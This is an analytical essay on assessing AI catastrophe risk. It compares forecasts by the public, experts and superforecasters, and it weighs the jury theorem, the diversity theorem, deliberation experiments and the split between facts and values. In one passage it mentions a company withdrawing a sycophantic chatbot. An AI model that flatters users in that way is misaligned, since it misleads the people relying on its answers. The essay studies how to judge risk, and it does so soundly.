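The superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the public. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the public's median forecast improved on that by about 84% as much as the superforecasters did. It was also closer to the truth than the superforecasters on 22% of the questions.

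These figures overstate how accurate a typical member of the public is, because the researchers scored the median of many people's answers to each question, and one person's wild guess hardly affects a median. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. Until an event is settled, the market scores partly measure agreement with other forecasters rather than accuracy, because ForecastBench compares each forecast with the current market price.

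AI models have since overtaken the public at forecasting. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. The public's median was behind the leading models. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters too. The best of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

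*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from a comparison in which people and AI systems answered the same questions at the same time. Ten professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but the margin was far too small to distinguish from chance.

An official who wants the odds of an ordinary event next month has little reason to survey the public, because a good AI system will probably give a better answer for less money. This is much less clear for catastrophes. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that researchers still need to find out how quickly the models' success declines as questions become less conventional.

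### What the public expects from AI

ForecastBench mostly covers topics other than AI, such as shares and wars. The best source for forecasts about AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the same institute began in June 2025. Every month or so, the institute sends the same questions to several hundred experts, about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

Murphy and colleagues recruited the public sample from people who had worked hard in the institute's earlier studies, then looked for more Republicans over 50 and more people with no education beyond high school. They weighted the answers to match the US population in age, sex, race, income, education and party. The sample is probably still more careful and better informed than the public as a whole, because the weighting doesn't correct for participants' greater willingness to answer long questionnaires.

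The table compares the groups' answers from two surveys in the spring of 2026. The first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and the others from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the next survey, which was about benefits.

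| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 35% | 62% | 70% |
| Longest software task that AI will complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year when that reaches 8 hours | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Share of respondents who expect AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 42% | 57.5% | 69.8% |

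The public gave a serious AI accident or attack about half the probability that superforecasters did, although people often assume that the public exaggerates the dangers of new technology. Yet the public was the most pessimistic group about AI's overall effect. The two answers are compatible if the public expects AI to be less capable than experts do and also dislikes what it will do to ordinary life. For instance, 39% of the public thought that AI would make people worse at difficult decisions.

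The public's forecasts of AI progress have so far been too low. In 2025 the median member of the public expected AI to score 50% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student several days each. The median expert expected 75%. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The public also underestimated the length of software tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. On 8 May, while people were still answering the survey, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

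Todd judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most and that experts had come closer. Todd, a panel member who had argued since early 2025 that progress would be fast, informally reviewed selected forecasts and did not score the whole panel. The numbers are easy to check, though, and the experts did not do well either. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic growth by September 2026.

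The public's forecasts may have been low because people outside the field had heard less about how fast the models were improving. This seems likelier than careless answering, since Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in earlier studies with those who had not, and neither group consistently expected more progress. The public also changed its views less. The institute asked twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

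### Two per cent, or one in 30 million?

During the 2022 tournament, Karger's team also surveyed several hundred members of the public online. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. Karger told Rodriguez that he first wondered whether the team had learned anything from the other two groups, since it could have just asked random people on the internet.

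The team then showed the same people the real probabilities of eight or ten rare events and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

The second answer should not be treated as the corrected one. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They seem to have meant that extinction was very unlikely, without having a particular number in mind. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and, when a journalist pressed her, put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

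Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a talk at Harvard University. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% in answer to a similar question. The audience was self-selected, like the paying members of the AI Risk Inquiry, and the two surveys differed in wording and date, so the results don't show how much lay people in general differ from researchers.

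The list of rare events might have lowered superforecasters' and experts' medians, as it did lay people's, but Karger's team had not yet shown it to them when he gave the interview.

### Dread, control and neglected odds

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about why lay people and experts rate risks differently. Paul Slovic made the best-known defence of the public's judgement. His 1987 paper *Perception of Risk* described how different groups had ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th.

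When Slovic and his colleagues asked the same lay groups for the number of deaths in an average year, the groups gave nuclear power the lowest figure on the list. This counts against the simplest explanation, that lay people thought nuclear power killed more people than it did. Many of them, however, expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year.

Slovic concluded that experts and lay people meant different things by "risk". Experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths, while lay people's rankings also reflected whether a hazard was dreadful, uncontrollable, involuntary, unfairly shared, or able to kill many people at once. A second group of features concerned whether the hazard was new, invisible or poorly understood. Slovic thought that lay people sometimes lacked information but had a richer idea of risk than experts, and that experts should respect it.

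AI has nearly all of these features. On Slovic's view, someone who calls AI riskier than cars needn't believe it will kill more people next year. She may be objecting that she had no say in it, or that a disaster might be impossible to stop, and AI does differ from cars in both ways. This fits the panel's results, in which the public gave a major accident the lowest odds but was still the most negative about AI.

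In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad it would be and almost stop considering how likely it is. One of his main pieces of evidence was an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a risk. To avoid a possible $20 loss, the median was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid a painful electric shock, the median was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%, an increase of less than half for a risk 99 times as likely.

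The participants only imagined these choices, and receiving a shock is not much like reading about AI. But if people respond to AI catastrophe in the same way, telling them that the chance is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in a million will hardly change how much they want governments to do about it. Sunstein thought that governments should not simply follow such demands, since the money might save more lives elsewhere. He also suspected that "dread" sometimes just meant a vivid picture of the worst case.

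Slovic and Sunstein could both be right, because Slovic's evidence is mainly about which features of a harm people care about, while Sunstein's is about whether they adjust for its probability. Someone can have good reasons to mind an uncontrollable disaster more than a controllable one and still react the same way to very different odds. Sunstein's finding is more worrying for an assessor who needs a probability.

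Neither of them showed that experts are free of these habits. In 2001 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies comparing experts with the public and found little good evidence that the experts judged risk more accurately. Many of the studies had asked experts about hazards outside their specialism or lacked reliable figures for checking the answers.

### No record for an event that has never happened

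A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the events they give a 10% chance happen. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. There are none for human extinction, and no one would be alive to score the forecasts if it happened.

If humanity survives the century, that single outcome would favour the superforecasters over the AI experts by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would require humanity to survive about 112 centuries with the same risk in each.

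The institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the tournament's 38 settled questions and how much risk they saw by 2100. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about extinction much as the least accurate did. Forecasting skill may still be useful on long-term questions, but these accuracy scores didn't help in deciding whether to trust the 3% or the 0.38% estimate.

Long-range forecasts are hard to assess partly because people who disagree about the end of the century may agree about next year. On the expert panel, the public and the superforecasters differed by only half an hour on how long a task AI would manage by the end of 2026, but by nine years on when it would manage an eight-hour task. Accuracy on the first question is weak evidence of accuracy on the second, and weaker still of accuracy about extinction.

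Karger described a later search for short-term events that might settle the disagreement. Of the 22 participants, some put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and the others at about 0.1%. They estimated how much each possible event before 2030 would change their minds. Even the most informative one was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. Both groups thought AI would probably be better than people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, so they disagreed mainly about what would happen afterwards, which no test before 2030 could show.

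*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people may also forecast less carefully when a result that could embarrass them is further away. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were. Such carelessness could affect anyone whose forecast won't be checked in their lifetime, including people who are sure there is no danger.

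A layperson's 2% and an expert's 3% therefore have the same weakness. The expert has reasons that others can examine, and on current evidence knows more about how fast AI is improving, which bears on the risk. That makes the expert's reasons worth examining, but it doesn't justify trusting the percentage. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give planners similar advice about forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. They recommend using forecasts to decide which situations to prepare for, without treating any single number as correct, because the field has too few settled forecasts to calibrate anyone.

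Assessors can score forecasts of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Researchers did this for the laboratory trial with 153 beginners, and the superforecasters' predictions were much closer to the result than the virologists'. Anyone could have entered a forecast, including a school science technician who had watched hundreds of beginners make mistakes, and the researchers would have known within months how accurate it was.

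## Does deliberation make a group's judgement more accurate?

Members of the public forecast less accurately than superforecasters, but a group can be right more often than any of its members. Epistemic democrats, who defend democracy by arguing that it tends to reach correct answers, rely heavily on this. If they are right, an assembly of ordinary people might judge AI risk well even though no member could do so alone. Epistemic democrats offer two arguments, one about counting votes and the other about combining different ways of thinking.

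### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the argument about votes in 1785. Suppose that *n* people (an odd number) vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person is right with probability *p*, independently of everyone else. Then

P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), adding up every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

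where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. Each term is the probability that exactly *k* people are right.

If *p* is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 1 as the group grows. In a group of 101 people who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time, which is better than a single specialist who is right 80% of the time.

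If *p* is below one half, the theorem works in reverse, and a larger group is less likely to be right. With 101 people at 0.45, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. The public may well be in this position on some questions about AI, since it has underestimated how fast AI is improving. If someone had held a vote in 2025 on whether AI would pass 75% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, most people would presumably have voted no, and a larger electorate would have been even more likely to be wrong.

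The theorem also doesn't show that a large group of citizens is more accurate than a small group of specialists. If nine specialists were each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, their majority would be right about 90% of the time.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) points out that real jurors confer, but keeping them apart would not be enough to make their judgements independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence each other still tend to make the same mistakes if they have seen the same evidence or learned to think about it in the same way.

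### What a shared briefing does

Suppose everyone in an assembly relies on the same briefing. It is sound 70% of the time, and each member is then right with probability 0.636. The other 30% of the time it is misleading, and each member is right with probability 0.35. The average member is exactly as accurate as before:

0.7 × 0.636 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.55

But the members now tend to be right or wrong together. After a sound briefing, a majority of 101 is right about 99.7% of the time. After a misleading one, it is right about 0.1% of the time. Overall, the majority is right with probability

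0.7 × 0.997 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.70

| Number of people | Majority right, if independent | Majority right, with a shared briefing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 11 | 63% | 62% |
| 101 | 84% | 70% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 70% |

Sharing a briefing makes almost no difference to accuracy in a group of 11, but a huge difference in a group of 1,001. The extra people can cancel out each other's individual mistakes but not a mistake in the briefing. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves that as a group with shared evidence grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

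Members of an assembly may all learn about AI from the same few invited experts. If those experts all wrongly believe that a model can't help a novice make a weapon, 40 members who agree with them don't provide 40 separate reasons to believe it. A large majority may only show that the experts were persuasive.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that deliberation generally leaves people better informed, but they also describe "correlation neglect", the habit of treating linked sources as independent. If three speakers base their estimates on the same survey, a member may feel she has heard the claim confirmed three times.

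Adding people helps when each of them brings separate evidence. If assessors ask 101 purchasing clerks at different universities whether anyone checks who placed an order, even the hundredth answer adds something, because each clerk reports on a different office. But an extra member of an assembly adds only another interpretation of the same briefing, unless she knows something relevant from her own life.

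Organisers can also reduce the risk from a shared briefing by holding three separate assemblies with different experts and taking the majority verdict. If each assembly had 101 members and the briefings went wrong independently, that verdict would be right about 78% of the time, compared with 70% for a single assembly of any size. The real gain would probably be smaller, because AI experts read the same papers.

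Discussion itself could help more. Suppose members cross-examined the experts and heard a rival expert respond, and this raised each member's chance of being right after a misleading briefing from 0.35 to 0.55. The majority of 101 would then be right about 95% of the time. This is probably the best argument for deliberation, because a modest improvement in people's ability to spot a bad briefing makes the group much more accurate. The Cambridge board, which heard scientists contradict each other, had a better chance of achieving this improvement than an assembly that hears a few introductory talks. But the 0.55 is an assumption, and only an experiment could show whether discussion helps that much.

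### Does diversity trump ability?

Condorcet's theorem holds even if everyone thinks alike, as long as their mistakes are independent. Hong and Page's argument in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) depends on people thinking differently. In their model, a problem has many possible answers, and each solver has a method for getting from one answer to a better one. When one solver gets stuck, the next takes over, and the group stops only when nobody can improve the answer.

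Romaniega's *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) illustrates this with a problem that has four possible answers, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Ann can get from 1/4 to 1/2 and from 3/4 to 1, but she gets stuck at 1/2. Bob can only get from 1/2 to 3/4. If they start from a random answer, Ann reaches 0.75 on average and Bob 0.69, so Ann is the better solver. Ten people who think exactly like Ann still average 0.75, because they all get stuck in the same place. Ann and Bob together always reach the best answer.

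Hong and Page's theorem assumes that:

- no solver ever makes an answer worse
- no solver can always find the best answer
- for every other answer, at least one solver can improve it
- one solver is better on average than all the rest.

Hong and Page concluded that, for some group sizes, a random group will do better than a group of the same size made up of the best individuals from a larger random pool. They summed this up as "diversity trumps ability".

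Hong and Page also ran a simulation with 2,000 possible answers, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Over 50 trials, groups of ten random solvers averaged 94.5, while groups of the ten best averaged 92.6. But the solvers hardly differed in ability. In the run described in detail, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. A virologist and a random member of the public differ much more in their ability to judge how hard it is to grow a virus.

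Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, used the theorem in her case for choosing representatives by lot. In *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, Landemore (2013) argued that in general "more is smarter". She reasoned that nobody can know in advance which ways of thinking a country's future problems will require, so an assembly should contain as many as possible, and a lottery is a good way to get them. In October 2026 she applied her ideas to AI on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws*, discussing why officials, technical experts and AI companies should not decide alone what AI is for.

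The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated, because it needs the extra condition that no two answers have the same value, and that it is trivial once corrected. Her main complaint was that it relies on unlimited copies of each solver. Suppose there are six solvers, and each roll of a die adds a copy of one of them to a group. After fifty rolls, the group will almost certainly include all six. If the die is instead rolled 10,000 times and only the fifty best solvers are kept, they will be fifty copies of the same one. The theorem therefore compares all the solvers, including the best one, with the best one alone. An employer choosing among job applicants, or a country choosing an assembly, never faces that choice.

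Thompson also repeated the simulation. Groups she had designed to be as diverse as possible did worse than a typical random group, so she attributed the result to randomness rather than diversity.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Kuehn called Thompson's objections to the theorem incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, though he thought the point about randomness was valuable. Singer disputed even that point in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), arguing that the outcome depends on how one measures diversity. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. They thought the missing condition was easy to add.

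But Grim and colleagues also found a more serious problem with using the result against experts. In the original simulation, the value of an answer is unrelated to the value of the answer next to it. A solver who does best on one problem is therefore no more likely than anyone else to do well on the next, so the "best" solvers are lucky rather than skilled. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring answers similar values, success on one problem carried over to others, as real expertise does, and groups of experts usually beat the more diverse groups.

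The replies defend the simulation fairly well, but they don't justify using it to argue for citizens' assemblies. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which also replicated the models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that we can't reliably use the models to determine when.

The theorem can't apply to yes-or-no questions, as Weymark showed in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015). If there are only two answers, somebody must be able to get from the wrong one to the right one. That person would then always find the right answer, but the theorem assumes that nobody always does. But Condorcet's theorem is about a choice between two answers, so Landemore's two main arguments apply to different kinds of question.

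The model also assumes that everyone recognises a better answer as soon as somebody proposes it. Benson, in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, criticises Landemore for relying on this "oracle assumption", arguing that political problems are too complex for it to hold.

The assumption that a group can recognise a better answer is more reasonable for some parts of a risk assessment than for others. Assessors can often check the steps of a newly suggested route to a weapon, so a diverse group could improve a list of scenarios if one of its members knew of a scenario missing from the list. But when members disagree about the probability of a catastrophe, none of them can tell whose estimate is better.

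### Experiments with known answers

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with 5,180 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires on 24 September 2015. Each person first answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

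The main analysis covered the 280 groups with complete data, or 1,400 people. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 people's first answers. Individuals' error also fell after discussion, by 31%. On the questions that weren't discussed, averaging people's second answers reduced the error by less than 3% compared with averaging their first, so most of the improvement didn't come from having a second try.

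To see how twenty people could beat 1,400, suppose that everyone's guess tends to be wrong by the same amount *b*, and that individual guesses also vary around this with variance *v*. If the guesses are otherwise independent, then

expected squared error of the average = b² + v/n

If people guess 50 metres too high on average, with a standard deviation of 100 metres, the typical error of one guess is about 112 metres. Averaging 100 guesses reduces it to 51 metres, but averaging 10,000 only reduces it to 50. Adding more people can't remove the shared error, but discussion might, if somebody gives a good reason for a lower number. Navajas and colleagues found that the groups' agreed answers were less biased than the average of their members' first answers. In a repeat of the experiment with 100 students, participants said they had mostly reached agreement by sharing arguments, rather than averaging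 their guesses or following the most confident person.

This is good evidence that discussion can improve accuracy, but the advantage came from combining the answers of several groups. The agreed answers of one or two groups were no better than the average of the same five or ten people's first answers. Discussion made the answers within each group more alike but pushed the groups further apart, and averaging several groups cancelled much of that difference. A single assembly that comes to one conclusion doesn't get this benefit, but organisers could get some of it by letting small tables finish their discussions separately and then combining their answers.

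The questions were also easier to reason about than the chance of an AI catastrophe. Someone who has forgotten the height of the Eiffel Tower can estimate it by comparing the tower with a familiar building. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions whose answers are easy to judge. They also cite Landemore and Page's argument that people should exchange reasons when solving a problem but pool their estimates when making a prediction. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters remained far apart on the risk of extinction even after months of argument.

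Other experiments have shown how interaction can preserve a shared error or make it worse. Mercier and Claidière explain in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* that averaging works best when people's opinions are diverse and independent, and discussion tends to make them less so. In 2011 Lorenz and colleagues in Zurich asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them see other people's answers before trying again. The students who saw others' answers became more confident, and their answers became more alike but no more accurate as a group. They saw only numbers, not reasons, so the result doesn't tell us much about good discussion.

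In "hidden profile" experiments, a group discusses a decision, such as which of three job candidates is best. The facts given to everyone favour the wrong candidate, while each fact favouring the right one is given to only one or two members. The group could find the right answer by pooling what its members know, but people mostly talk about what they all know already. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod reviewed 65 such studies and found that these groups were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

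Groups tend to neglect facts that only one member knows. In an assembly on AI, for example, a member who has worked in a laboratory may be the only one who knows that the briefing is wrong about some step. A facilitator might be more likely to learn this by asking each member in private, before any discussion, what they know from their own work.

### How a Harvard audience changed its mind

The Harvard audience that gave high estimates of AI risk before a talk gave even higher ones afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes the talk, given in March 2026 by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions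 for another 13.

About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous survey before and after. They judged how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies continued developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the estimated mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Afterwards, 29 people chose a higher band than before, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

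People who had heard less about the subject beforehand changed their answers more:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The study had no control group that took the survey twice without hearing the talk, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the event from the effect of being asked again. Some people might have changed their answers without the talk, and others may have felt that they ought to agree with the speaker. Since far more people moved up than down, the event probably did cause much of the change, at least in this audience. But the audience had chosen to attend, and another 40 people answered only the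 first survey. Soares and Kestin also wrote the paper, so the speaker helped assess the effect of his own talk.

Even a perfect control group would not have shown that people's estimates became more accurate. That would require knowing the true probability, or at least whether it was above or below their first estimates. The audience's estimates moved closer to the truth if the real figure was 90%, but further from it if the figure was 5%.

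The pattern in the table doesn't settle the matter either. Newcomers might have moved most because they had most to learn, or because they had never heard the replies to Soares's arguments. If an equally skilled sceptic had given the talk, newcomers might have moved just as far in the other direction. The audience's average confidence also rose, especially among people with little earlier exposure. Soares and Kestin take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. That may be so, but the students in Zurich also became more confident without becoming more accurate.

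### An experiment that could show a gain in accuracy

Researchers could test deliberation with questions about AI that will have answers within months, such as how many novices will complete the tasks in an ongoing laboratory trial. They would randomly divide people into many small groups. Some groups would read a briefing and discuss it, while members of the others would read the same briefing and think about it alone for the same length of time. Everyone would privately write down probabilities before and after, and the researchers would calculate Brier scores once the answers were known. If scores improved more in the groups that talked, then discussion had made their members more accurate.

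The experiment would need many groups, because people who talk to each other don't provide independent results. Suppose that groups' average scores typically vary by 0.04 and discussion improves them by 0.02. Researchers would then need about 63 groups of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance. Even a well-run assembly could not provide that evidence on its own.

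Researchers could also put a mistake in some of the briefings, on a question whose answer they already knew, and tell the participants afterwards. This would measure how often people are right when their briefing is wrong, which accounted for the difference between 70% and 95% in the earlier example. Half of the groups given these briefings could include a technician who knew from her own work that the briefing was wrong. If those groups did no better than the other half, the technician's knowledge would not have improved the group's answer.

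## Can facts be left to experts and values to the public?

Until someone runs an experiment like that, one response is to stop asking assemblies for facts. Specialists would estimate the risk, and the public would decide how much of it to accept.

Many supporters of public participation also favor leaving facts to experts and values to the public. Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of a group that promotes citizens' assemblies, told a conference in Brussels that experts can say what is possible, but that public deliberation is needed to say what is desirable (reported in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*).

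### The case for dividing the work

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) works out the division in more detail. The post considers four tasks a government might give an assembly: setting values, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue would give assemblies the first and the last. In an emergency, officials would act alone, but within limits an assembly had helped set beforehand.

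Xiyue gives three reasons for keeping assemblies out of technical diagnosis. The first is that assemblies take time. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic chatbot within five days of starting to release it, and an assembly that meets over three weekends would barely have begun by then. The second is that members usually lack the specialised knowledge. The third is that the necessary information may be dangerous. Officials might have to give forty assembly members instructions for making a virus in order to explain exactly how a model had helped somebody make one.

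The arrangement also restrains experts. In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider near New York might produce a kind of matter that would destroy the Earth, and physicists wrote papers arguing that it was safe. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent objected that the acceptable risk of a catastrophe should not depend on the personal standards of whichever scientists a laboratory consulted. Suppose physicists could show only that the chance of destroying the planet was below 1 in 50 million. With six billion people alive, that could still mean an expected 120 deaths, and no one can work out from particle physics whether an experiment is worth that.

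Xiyue's three reasons are good, but they are about assemblies and incidents. A purchasing clerk can say in five minutes, without learning any virology, whether anyone at her university checks who placed an order. Companies also do much of their risk assessment before they release a model, when there is usually more time than in an emergency. The tasks Xiyue gives to assemblies need facts too. For example, members can't judge whether officials acted properly without finding out what the officials knew at the time.

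### When is a 2% risk too high?

Suppose a government must decide whether to restrict a new AI model. Restricting it would cost C, which includes the benefits people would lose. Without the restriction, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that would cost L. If the restriction is certain to prevent the disaster, the government should impose it when

p × L > C, which is the same as p > C/L

Two assessors agree that *p*, the probability of disaster, is 2%. One thinks the disaster would be 20 times as bad as the restriction, so her threshold for restricting the model is 1/20, or 5%, and she would release it. The other thinks it would be 100 times as bad, so his threshold is 1% and he would restrict the model. They may agree about how many people would die and which medicines would arrive late, and disagree only about how to weigh the deaths against the delays.

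| Probability of disaster | If L is 20 times C | If L is 100 times C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Release | Release |
| 2% | Release | Restrict |
| 6% | Restrict | Restrict |

The assessors' different values lead them to different decisions only when the probability is between 1% and 5%. If new evidence raised it to 6%, both would restrict the model, even though their values hadn't changed.

Other facts can change the decision too. If the restriction would prevent only 40% of such disasters, because people could use a foreign model instead, the thresholds rise to 12.5% and 2.5%. Both assessors would then release the model at 2%. Someone who knew how easily people get round export rules could therefore change the decision without knowing anything about AI.

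Some people would set the threshold far lower. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Price suggests commercial flying, with roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the species. The comparison is loose because it isn't clear what would count as one "flight" of AI. Still, anyone who accepted such a limit would hardly need to know whether the AI experts' 3% chance of extinction or the superforecasters' 0.38% was closer to the truth, because even the lower figure is 38,000 times that limit.

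### Belt buckles and rat livers

Even when experts supply *p* and the public compares C with L, the experts have to weigh the costs of being wrong while they work out *p*. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. The division therefore works less well than the example of the two assessors seems to show.

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner gave a classic argument that scientists cannot settle factual questions without making value judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much better evidence that a drug did not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan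 Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that was sure enough.

In 1956 another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses at all. They can report a probability and leave other people to act on it. He also pointed out that one finding may serve many purposes, and a mistake matters more for some than for others, so a scientist can't allow for them all.

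Rudner had already responded to the suggestion that scientists should report only probabilities. He argued that someone who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 2%. This isn't very convincing, because an assessor who is unsure can give a range. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but maintains that scientists who advise governments can't avoid value judgements in practice.

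In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas made a stronger case by looking at decisions scientists make before they have a probability to report. Her example was research on dioxin, the poison that contaminated the weedkiller 2,4,5-T. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed so much that they settled the diagnoses by majority vote.

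A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. Calling them all cancerous will raise false alarms, and companies may pay for unnecessary controls. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 reading.

Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally spread the pathologists' mistakes about equally across the groups. This couldn't fully work here because dioxin had visibly damaged the livers of rats on the two higher doses, so pathologists could recognise them. Most of the doubtful growths were in those same rats.

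Researchers also had to decide whether a low enough dose was completely safe. The rats on the lowest dose had no significant excess of tumours, but there were only 50 of them. If that dose gave cancer to one rat in 100, there would be a 60% chance that it caused no cancers in a group of 50. Countries that assumed a safe dose existed set limits about 100 times higher than those that did not, such as the United States. A larger study would have reduced both kinds of error, but a two-year study with 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

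Douglas thinks scientists may consider who would suffer from each kind of mistake when they decide how much proof to require, but she doesn't think values count as evidence. Wanting dioxin to be dangerous, for example, is no reason to believe that it is.

### The same choices in an AI assessment

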